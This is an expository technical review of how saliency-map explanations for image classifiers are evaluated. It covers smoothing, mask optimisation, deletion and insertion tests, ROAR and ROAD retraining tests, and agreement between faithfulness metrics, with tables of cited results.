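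A slightly lower infidelity doesn't always mean a more accurate map, because the map with the lowest infidelity can give nonzero values to cells the model ignores. In the four-cell photo where either wheel is enough, suppose each cell is hidden with probability 0.5. The score falls by 0.8 when both A and B are hidden and otherwise stays the same. The formula gives A and B a value of 0.32 each, and C and D a value of −0.08 each, with an infidelity of 0.048. The model ignores C and D, but the best map that gives them zero has a higher infidelity, 0.053. Adding up separate values can't reproduce a drop that occurs only when both wheels are missing, and the negative values on C and D partly compensate for that.

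Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on 50 images from each of three collections, hiding random squares:

| Images | Gradient | Gradient with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Map that minimises infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photos) | 15.99 | 13.94 | 16.03 | 15.90 | 2.27 |
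| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity in every case, though by only 0.01 on ImageNet. The map in the last column had far lower infidelity, as expected, because Yeh and colleagues computed it to minimise this measure.

They also prove that the infidelity of the smoothed map is at most C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the maps for the altered copies. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of those maps cancel. C₁ is small when the model's responses vary little from copy to copy compared with the errors in the maps' predictions. The theorem is stated for C₁ of at most about 0.71, but the bound only makes sense below 0.25, where the denominator is positive. So smoothing is guaranteed to help when the maps vary much more from copy to copy than the model's responses do.

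Too much smoothing can also increase infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

### Stable maps can still be wrong

In the same experiment, the maps became steadily more stable as the radius grew, even after they had started to become less faithful. Yeh and colleagues measure stability by sensitivity, the largest change in a map when the input changes slightly. A map that is the same for every photo has zero sensitivity but contains no information about the model.

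In their ImageNet results, sensitivity and infidelity did not fall together. SmoothGrad cut the sensitivity of gradient maps by about half, from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed their infidelity. The map with the lowest infidelity had the highest sensitivity, at 1.33, perhaps partly because of sampling error in its estimate.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses noise averaging to certify saliency maps pixel by pixel. Randomized smoothing comes from research on adversarial attacks, where averaging a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input guarantees that no sufficiently small change to that input can alter the result. For a saliency map, this guarantee is useful if someone might tamper with a photo to change its explanation. But it only covers stability, and a pixel can keep its place in the map under every small change even if the model ignores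 it.

### Masks that create their own evidence

Smoothness is easier to justify when software searches for a mask instead of drawing masks at random. Fong and Vedaldi found that such a search readily exploits quirks of the network. For a photo of a cup, it produced a mask with fine swirls along the rim. For another photo, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole unchanged. The network no longer recognised either altered photo, but neither mask showed which part of the original had mattered.

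They introduced three changes to prevent this. The software shifts the mask randomly by a few pixels, so the mask must work in several positions. It also builds the mask on a 28×28 grid before enlarging it, and it penalises differences between neighbouring mask values.

The penalty can't be the whole solution, because the settings listed for both failed masks include it. For the photo with the pole, it had its usual strength. That mask used a constant fill instead of a blur, and Fong and Vedaldi note that constant fills and noise make such artefacts easier to create because they allow sharp contrasts.

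They also accept that the artefacts explain part of the network's behaviour, but exclude them to learn how the network behaves on ordinary photos. That seems reasonable for most purposes, though someone studying adversarial attacks would want to see the artefacts.

The penalty brought a problem of its own. The software had to trade off the class score, the size of the mask and its roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no principled way to choose between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoided the trade-off by fixing the area:

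1. Choose an area, such as 5% of the photo.
2. Among sufficiently smooth masks of that area, find the one that leaves the highest class score when a blur replaces everything else.
3. Repeat for larger areas, up to 80%.
4. Report the smallest area whose score is at least as high as that of the whole photo.

To keep the masks smooth, the software reduces the value of each nearby pixel according to its distance, then gives the current pixel the largest result. This keeps the middle of a small visible region fully visible, where an ordinary blur would partly hide it, and limits how quickly the mask can fade.

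For a photo of a porcupine, a mask showing about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photo. But this method finds the smallest smooth region, which may be larger than the smallest region of any shape. For example, if a model relies on a few scattered pixels, a smooth mask has to include a margin around each of them.

Fong and colleagues checked how often the highest point of the map fell on the object, and didn't run deletion or insertion tests. On one collection with VGG16, it fell on the object in 88.0% of cases, compared with 86.9% for RISE. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, for the same reason as the comparison with boxes.

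### Evidence for the wrong class

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, give a reason to prefer smooth masks besides their appearance. The procedure that finds a mask keeping the score for "bird" high can often also find one that makes the model answer "frog", so a high score doesn't prove that the visible pixels explain the answer. For one bird photo, the model gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, yet a mask optimised for "frog" reached an insertion score of about 0.71 for that class, even with a smoothness penalty. The positions of the hidden pixels can act as a signal, much as a goldfish-shaped blank area did in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

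They therefore ask for a mask for each class and compare two numbers. Let f be the probability of the class for the intact photo, and g the insertion score of the mask for that class. Leaving aside some adjustments for very small probabilities,

completeness = min(g / f, 1)

soundness = min(f / g, 1).

Completeness is low when the model gives a class a high probability but the mask can't justify it. Soundness is low when the mask makes a class look more probable than it is under the model. For one photo, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak smoothness penalty, the mask for "desktop computer" had an insertion score of 0.29, so its soundness was only about 0.44. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the insertion score to 0.15 and raised the soundness to 0.89.

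Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern across ImageNet photos with a ResNet-18 network. These are the worse of the values for the model's top two classes, averaged over photos:

| How the software builds the mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Small grid, then enlarged | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With a grey fill, the mask made without the penalty scores 0.92 on the ordinary insertion test, and the mask made with it scores 0.67. The test only measures whether a mask can justify the model's answer, so it can't detect a procedure that justifies other answers almost as easily.

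Their theoretical result helps to explain why the penalty works. It concerns a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of contributions from separate inputs. Someone who can choose any set of inputs can pick only those with negative contributions and appear to justify the wrong answer. Suppose instead that the inputs are shuffled into a random order and the person can choose only an unbroken run of a certain length. If that length is great enough, the run almost certainly supports the classifier's real answer, because it mixes positive and negative contributions.

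After the shuffle, neighbouring inputs are unrelated. The restriction still works, so the reason can't be that the evidence is smooth. It works because it leaves fewer masks to choose from, and some other restriction might do the same while losing less detail.

Soundness has weaknesses as a measure of faithfulness. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a map of random values scored 0.69. Gupta and colleagues point out that a method can also raise its soundness by returning the same mask for every class. An accurate mask can also score badly. Suppose a photo contains an elephant and a zebra, and the model gives "elephant" 0.95 and "zebra" 0.05. Hiding the elephant may raise "zebra" to 0.9 because the model does recognise the zebra, but the mask then gets a soundness score close to zero. Gupta and colleagues leave photos with several correct labels as an open question.

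### How blurring moves credit

Blurring a finished map is different from smoothing a mask, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's score is 0.9 and depends on two pixels in a row of eight. Hiding pixel 3 lowers the score by 0.6, and hiding pixel 6 lowers it by 0.2. A simple blur gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
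|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred map | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

Pixels 2 and 4, which do not affect the model's output, now rank above pixel 6. The deletion test therefore removes them before pixel 6, and the deletion score worsens from 0.175 to 0.225. With the same fill, the insertion score falls from 0.825 to 0.775.

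Blurring can also make a map more accurate. If the model relies about equally on every pixel in a wide region, and the map has independent random errors at each pixel, averaging nine neighbouring pixels cuts the typical error to a third. Blurring should therefore improve a map when the model relies on regions wider than the blur and the map's errors are large, and make it worse when the model relies on fine detail and the map was already accurate.

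### Noise that belongs to the model

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) removed noise with a known cause. Many networks shrink an image by applying a small grid of weights at every second position. Each pixel is then multiplied by only some of the weights, so the gradient alternates between neighbouring pixels like a checkerboard. The pattern is especially strong in maps computed at the network's hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues wanted to use these maps because they show more detail than maps from the last layer and less noise than maps from the input.

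They tried three remedies, on ImageNet networks and on networks that detect tumours in tissue images. The first, a surrogate, replaces each shrinking step with a smoother one trained to give the same output. The second averages each gradient over four slightly shifted versions, without changing the model's predictions. The third runs each shrinking step on four shifted inputs and averages the results, which changes the model itself.

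The smoother maps of tumour images were easier to read, and some showed individual cell nuclei. The deletion and insertion results below are for DeepLIFT, a method related to gradients, and are averaged over the ImageNet networks and their layers. Roughness is the total difference between neighbouring map values, and its average also includes one tumour network.

| Technique | Change in roughness | Change in insertion score | Change in deletion score (a rise is worse) |
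|---|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Averaged shrinking steps | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

Deletion scores got worse the more a technique smoothed the maps. The result for averaged shrinking steps is hard to interpret because that technique also reduced ResNet34's accuracy from 73.29% to 53.25%. Averaging the gradients is a cleaner test because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It improved the insertion score very slightly but made the deletion score clearly worse in relative terms. The absolute change may be small, since the best deletion scores for ResNet34 and ResNet50 were only about 0.045.

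Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks rely on some pixels more than others because of the shrinking steps. If so, the checkerboard is partly accurate, and removing it shifts some credit to pixels that matter less. This is the first of Smilkov and colleagues' two explanations, and here the network's design gives a reason to believe it.

### Good masks without a smoothness penalty

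A recent method gets high scores without a smoothness penalty. *What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, which searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a chosen output of the model. The output can be the class probability, the network's summary of the whole image, or its internal description of each patch. The software minimises

E[ ‖g(altered photo) − g(original photo)‖² ] + λ·α

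where g is the chosen output, α is a budget for how much of the photo may stay visible, and λ sets the price of a larger budget. A mix of a heavily blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the same photo fills the hidden regions. At each step, the software also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the altered photo. This should make fragile specks less useful, as Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts did, because a mask has to keep working under all these changes.

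SEAMS starts with soft masks because its search requires small adjustments. The masks end up almost entirely black and white, so the final map has sharp borders.

The table shows the average class probability, in per cent, for two vision transformers. The first test removes pixels from least to most important, up to 90% of the photo. The second keeps only the most important 10% and fills in the rest by estimating each hidden pixel from its surroundings. Higher is better in both.

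| Method | Least important first, ViT-B/16 | Least important first, DeiT-III | Top 10% kept, ViT-B/16 | Top 10% kept, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 56.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

When only a tenth of the photo stays visible, the two smoothing methods come last, and the speckled maps of integrated gradients do about twice as well as extremal perturbations, possibly because smooth regions fill part of the small visible area with pixels that the model doesn't need. But the methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

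SEAMS also has an advantage in these tests because it searches for pixels that preserve the model's output, which is what the tests score. The paper acknowledges that the masks are sufficient only with the fill used during the search, but SEAMS still leads in the second test, which uses a different fill.

Some evidence suggests that the masks describe the network and don't just outline the object. Masks for one network had an average correlation of about 0.84 when the search for the class probability started from different random seeds. The correlation between masks for a vision transformer and ConvNeXt was only 0.27. Masks that just traced the object would have agreed much better across the two networks.

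## Do the tests measure what the model relies on, or how it reacts to damaged images?

Deletion and insertion both run the model on off-distribution images, meaning altered photos that look unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the score for "car" falls when black pixels cover the wheels. The model may have relied on the wheels, or the black patch itself may have lowered the score. The deletion curve looks the same either way.

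Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much damage to images can itself affect a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68% of intact photos correctly got 0.5% of the altered ones right. New networks trained on photos with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels held most of the information needed to classify the photos, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such photos.

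Removing scattered pixels at random is an extreme case because it isolates each pixel that remains. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also tested a random removal order alongside Grad-CAM and several gradient methods, and attributes the falling scores partly to isolated pixels and partly to lost information.

This matters mainly because maps damage the photo differently. A speckled map makes thousands of small holes and a smooth map makes a few large ones, so the network may react differently to the two even if they rank the evidence equally well. A fragment can also resemble an object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a restored oval that a classifier takes for a balloon. The score then depends partly on something the test added to the picture.

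### When the method and the test hide pixels in the same way

RISE fades regions to the mean colour and records the class score. The deletion test in the RISE paper also records the class score, after setting pixels to the same colour. Suppose a network lowers its score for "kite" whenever a grey patch interrupts the sky, but not when one stretch of sky is swapped for another. RISE will mark the sky as important, and deletion with a grey fill will confirm it. RISE computes its map from thousands of the network's reactions to grey patches, which a gradient method does not use.

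This circularity probably distorts comparisons of RISE with gradient methods more than comparisons with hard occlusion, because occlusion can use the same fill. If anything, the deletion test's abrupt removal of pixels is more like a hard patch than a soft mask.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* shows how much it can matter whether a test hides pixels with the same kind of fill used to find the mask. During its search for a mask, SEAMS fills the hidden regions with blurred and distorted copies of the photo. With the masks applied to ten test images, the class probability averaged 0.934 when the hidden pixels were blurred and 0.682 when they were grey. For a photo of a spaniel, it was 0.93 with the blur and 0.34 with grey. Some of this difference is not due to circularity, because a blurred background still contains information about the scene that the network can use.

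The paper also tested masks on a network that wasn't used to find them. With 10% of the pixels kept, masks made for a small vision transformer gave a class probability of 58.8% on that transformer and 53.6% on a ConvNeXt network. The masks evidently don't depend on quirks of a single network, but this doesn't make them more faithful to the first network, since a mask that only outlined the object might transfer just as well.

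### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with off-distribution images by making them normal for the model. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the most important pixels, such as the top 50%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
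4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five such networks.

If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the accuracy a lot, because those are the pixels that matter. The paper also reports the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others. The table shows the accuracy in per cent on photos of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101). Networks trained on intact photos reached 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101.

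| Ranking | Birds, top 90% removed | Birds, top 10% kept | Dishes, top 90% removed | Dishes, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |

By this test, gradient maps are worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad is worse still. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest hardly affects a retrained network. The squared variant of SmoothGrad, which squares the gradient from each noisy copy of the image before averaging, does far better than a random ranking.

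The columns for kept pixels suggest an explanation. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so each pair of columns compares the two ends of a ranking. For SmoothGrad, the lowest and highest tenths are about equally informative, and both are much more informative than a random tenth. The lowest pixels have strongly negative gradients, and they can matter as much as pixels with positive ones. SmoothGrad therefore seems to find informative pixels but rank many of them near the bottom instead of the top.

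Hooker and colleagues checked whether the sign explains everything by squaring single gradient maps without averaging. These maps did only slightly better than random, so the averaging matters too. For any set of gradients g,

mean of g² = (mean of g)² + variance of g.

If a pixel's gradient is large but changes sign from copy to copy, the ordinary average is close to zero, while the average of the squares stays large. The squared variant therefore highlights the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was designed to average away. Hooker and colleagues note that it tends to remove whole objects and leave open why it works so well.

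### A different model

ROAR tests a different network from the one that the maps explain, an obvious weakness that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection and argues that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

Suppose the original network relies on the road to recognise cars. If the tester removes the road because a faithful map highlights it, a new network can learn to use the wheels instead, and its accuracy may not fall at all. Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, since the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is plausible but uncertain, because the pixels may contain information that the original network never learned to use.

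They illustrate the problem with artificial data in which each example has 16 numbers. Only four contain a signal about the label, and all 16 contain a shared noise term much larger than the signal. When the researchers removed the 12 numbers without a signal first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the four informative numbers. They conclude that retraining correctly exposes a bad ranking.

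But the other 12 numbers were useful to the original model because they reveal the shared noise, which it can subtract from the four numbers that contain the signal. Replacing the 12 with constants ruins the subtraction. A new model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative numbers with each other. If faithfulness concerns what the original model's output depended on, the 12 numbers did matter, and retraining hides that.

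ROAR thus measures a property of the data, namely which pixels contain information about the class that the other pixels can't replace. That is more useful to someone choosing which measurements to collect than to an auditor who wants to know why a particular network made a particular decision.

### The shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a problem that retraining creates. A classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the tester replaces the object with grey. A network retrained on these images can learn that a grey hole on the left means "left". Its accuracy then stays perfect, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

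To see how much this matters for real images, they trained a network on masks for images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photos. A retrained network could therefore do well by using the shape of the removed area and ignoring the remaining pixels.

Rong and colleagues express this using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered photo. Then

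I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class to someone who knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask adds for someone who has seen the altered photo. With a grey fill, anyone can read the mask off the photo, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the result.

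Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the mask hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so a network can't recognise the averaging.

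The new fill made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With the mean colour as fill and retrained networks, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With ROAD's fill, it was 0.61. The rankings from the original network also agreed well with those from retrained ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to grade one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

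SmoothGrad's ranking also depended on how the removed pixels were filled in. Rong and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients and compared the result with three related methods. When they filled in the mean colour, SmoothGrad ranked last if they removed the most important pixels first, but best if they started with the least important. With ROAD's fill, it ranked best in both orders. Its masks were also among those that revealed the most about the class. SmoothGrad's bad result under ROAR may therefore have come partly from the shape of its masks, although the photos in Hooker and colleagues' experiments were much larger.

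Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right, since they could share a bias. The way ROAD fills in removed pixels has a bias that matters for smooth maps. It can restore an isolated pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, but it turns a large hole into a featureless blur.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* kept 10% of each photo and used ROAD to fill in the rest. A vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6% when the kept pixels were scattered at random, and 13.5% when they formed a box in the centre. Keeping the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave 28.3%, so on this test the method did worse than random selection.

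Changing the fill also reordered the ten methods that the paper compared on a larger vision transformer by removing the least important pixels first. Integrated gradients rose from eighth place with the mean colour to first with ROAD. Extremal perturbations, which searches for smooth masks, fell from joint fifth to ninth. ROAD's bias towards scattered pixels could explain both changes. The paper suggests another reason for the rise of integrated gradients: the pixels it ranks lowest are evidence against the class, and ROAD removes that evidence. SmoothGrad came last with both fills.

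### Blurring a map improves its score

If scattered pixels are easy to fill in, a test that removes the most important pixels first should favour maps that mark solid areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR strongly favours such maps. They compared two rankings on bird photos, both of which contain no information about any model. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle. With half of each photo gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle, so ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

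They then blurred the maps from various methods, without using the photo or the model, and ran the tests again. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. Across methods, the roughness of the masks explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a similar case. Its own maps did slightly worse under ROAR than those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, and smoothing them closed the gap.

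Blurring a saliency map can make it more accurate by averaging out random errors. Song and colleagues argue that a better score after blurring can't reflect a better explanation, because processing a map without access to the model can't add information about the model. The premise is a theorem, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a map can become more accurate without gaining information. For example, multiplying a perfect map by −1 puts every pixel in the wrong order but preserves the information, and multiplying by −1 again makes the map perfect. The random rectangle is more convincing evidence, because its score can't have come from accuracy about the model.

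Researchers still use ROAD as a safeguard. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports ROAD results to show that its gains don't come from information leaked through the shape of the removed pixels. Given the findings of Song and colleagues, a comparison between a smooth map and a speckled one should also include a blurred version of the speckled map. If blurring alone eliminates the difference in scores, the smooth map probably scored higher because it was smooth.

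### Subtracting one order from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff kept the original model and varied how the test hides pixels. They proposed SRG, the difference between the two areas, because the two removal orders gave inconsistent rankings.

A simple case shows why the difference should help. Suppose strangeness lowers the score by an amount that depends on how many patches the test has hidden, but not on which ones. Both curves then fall by the same amount at every step, and the subtraction removes the effect. In the earlier example of the four-patch car photo, lowering the three middle points of each curve by 0.1 changes the areas from 0.3125 and 0.6625 to 0.2375 and 0.5875, and the SRG stays at 0.35. If strangeness halves those scores instead, the SRG falls to 0.175, but every map's SRG halves, so their ranking stays the same.

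SRG reduces the off-distribution problem but doesn't solve it, because its correction fails when the damage depends on which patches the test hides. A balloon-shaped hole may appear when patches are hidden in one order but not in the other, and the holes made by following a smooth map may disrupt the network less than those made by following a speckled one.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

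Vision transformers make it possible to hide part of a photo without using a fill, such as a grey square, that the network could misread. In each layer, a transformer updates its description of a patch using a weighted average of information from the others. Attention masking sets the weights for the hidden patches to zero, so they contribute nothing to the average.

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fills on their breast MRI classifier, which sorts scans into three classes (no lesion, benign or malignant). The test set had 116 scans. Two of the fills, black and white, were well outside the scans' brightness range. The third used the lowest brightness found in each scan. The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and HiResCAM all combine gradients with the network's internal activity, as Grad-CAM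 does.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest brightness in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With a black fill, the best method beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. A tester who used only the black fill would have concluded that none of these methods worked.

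The scores with black patches may be so similar because the classifier stopped responding to the scan. If a classifier gives the same three probabilities for every image, its confidence in the true class, averaged equally over the three classes, is exactly one third. The scores with black are all close to that value, which fits this explanation if they measure confidence in the true class. Apparently a few black patches were enough to stop the classifier from responding to the scan, and after that it hardly mattered which patches were blacked out next.

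Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but the effect in their deletion scores is milder. Gradient attention rollout came first with black, Grad-CAM came first with white and with the lowest brightness, and the two tied when attention masking was used. The differences between them were always small. The fill mostly affected how clearly the test separated good maps from random ones.

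The lowest-brightness fill separated the best method from random by 0.153, almost as much as attention masking did. This is also encouraging for people who can't use attention masking. The black fill may have done badly because it was so extreme. The mean colour in the RISE tests is much milder, so those tests are probably more informative than the column for black would suggest.

Attention masking only works on transformers, and it hides whole patches, so it can't test whether a map ranks the pixels within a patch correctly. A network trained on complete images may also react oddly when most of the patches are missing. But Poolpol and colleagues also ran insertion with attention masking on the MRI data, so subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives the SRG. For the random ranking it is 0.505 − 0.512 = −0.007, reassuringly close to the expected zero, while Grad-CAM gets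 0.301 and gradient attention rollout 0.285.

### RISE and hard occlusion with a different fill

The MRI study tested neither RISE nor hard occlusion. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) compared the two in *POLY-CAM*, using a blur as the fill for both deletion and insertion. They used 2,000 ImageNet photos, 6,000 masks for RISE, and the same sliding window as Petsiuk and colleagues.

| Network and method | Deletion | Insertion | SRG |
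|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, RISE | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| VGG16, sliding window | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50, RISE | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50, sliding window | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

RISE still does better than the sliding window on deletion, with scores 22% and 15% lower, compared with 15% and 24% lower in the original experiment. Its lead in the original deletion test therefore can't have come entirely from a match between the test's fill and the mean colour RISE uses to hide regions. A preference for smooth maps is also unlikely to explain the lead, because a sliding window with so much overlap produces smooth maps too.

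RISE's advantage over the sliding window on insertion almost disappears in Englebert and colleagues' study. On ResNet50, the sliding window scored 0.66 both there and in the RISE paper, but RISE scored 0.67, down from 0.73 in its own paper. Sakowicz's rerun of RISE gave 0.66. A different blur is unlikely to explain Englebert and colleagues' lower score for RISE, because the sliding window's score didn't change. RISE's original lead was therefore probably too large, though Englebert and colleagues' smaller sample leaves some doubt.

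Comparisons between RISE and gradient methods are less reliable. Møller and colleagues found that, on ConvNeXt, RISE scored worse than integrated gradients with the usual pair of fills but better whenever deletion and insertion used the same fill. The preference for solid areas also benefits RISE whenever the most important pixels are removed first.

None of these studies changed the fill while comparing hard and soft versions of the same random masks, so whether soft borders help is as uncertain under ROAD or attention masking as under the original tests. Pihlgren and Främling measured the gains from per-pixel credit with SRG, which offers some protection against the effects of the fill, but the gains could still differ under ROAD because per-pixel credit changes the order of pixels within a region. That order determines whether the test removes scattered pixels, which ROAD can restore,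 or a solid block, which it can't.

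## Do different measures of faithfulness agree, and can they be checked against a known answer?

Two measures of faithfulness could rank the same maps in opposite orders, even if hiding a region left no trace that a network could misread. This is because the measures can test different claims about the model, and a map may be right about one claim but wrong about the other.

### Sufficient evidence and necessary evidence

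DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two measures for models that classify text. The benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each label. Let R be the set of words that an explanation picks out, and f the model's score for the class it predicted. Then

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(R removed).

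A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the score stays high when only the chosen words are kept, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls when they are removed. The same definitions work for regions of a photo. If both measures fill the removed regions in the same way, comprehensiveness is the intact photo's score minus the score at one point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency is the intact photo's score minus the score at one point on the insertion curve.

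Suppose a photo of a car contains two matching wheels, A and D, and a headlight, B. The model's score gains 0.6 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.4 if the headlight is visible, so the intact photo scores 1.0. One explanation highlights wheel A and another highlights headlight B.

| Explanation | Score with only this region | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this region | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
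|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Headlight B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The wheel scores higher on sufficiency, and the headlight scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. A wheel is the strongest single piece of evidence, but the model doesn't need this one because there is another.

Averaging over explanations of different sizes doesn't remove the conflict. Averaged over the top one, two and three regions of each ranking, the order A, B, D has the best sufficiency (0.13, against 0.20 for B, A, D), while B, A, D has the best comprehensiveness (0.60, against 0.47). B, A, D has the better SRG, but only because SRG weights the two measures equally.

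Shanklin and colleagues constructed a similar case using a model with four features and three explanations of one output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowered the model's score, so the conflict didn't require unusual model behaviour.

### How much the measures agree in practice

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. A psychologist would worry if two raters using the same test ranked the same people differently. Here each image plays the part of a rater, and the question is whether a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

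α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on one network, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The edge detector finds outlines in the photo without using the model. The highest alpha was 0.48, for replacing the 100 most important pixels with the mean colour. It was 0.37 without the edge detector, and 0.13 with random colours as the fill.

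Alpha could be low even if the metric is sound, since one method may really be better on some images and worse on others. The average scores were also very precise because there were so many images, but an average is little help to someone choosing a map for one photo. Alpha rose steadily as the test removed more pixels, and the test stopped at 100 pixels, only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image, so a longer test might have been more consistent.

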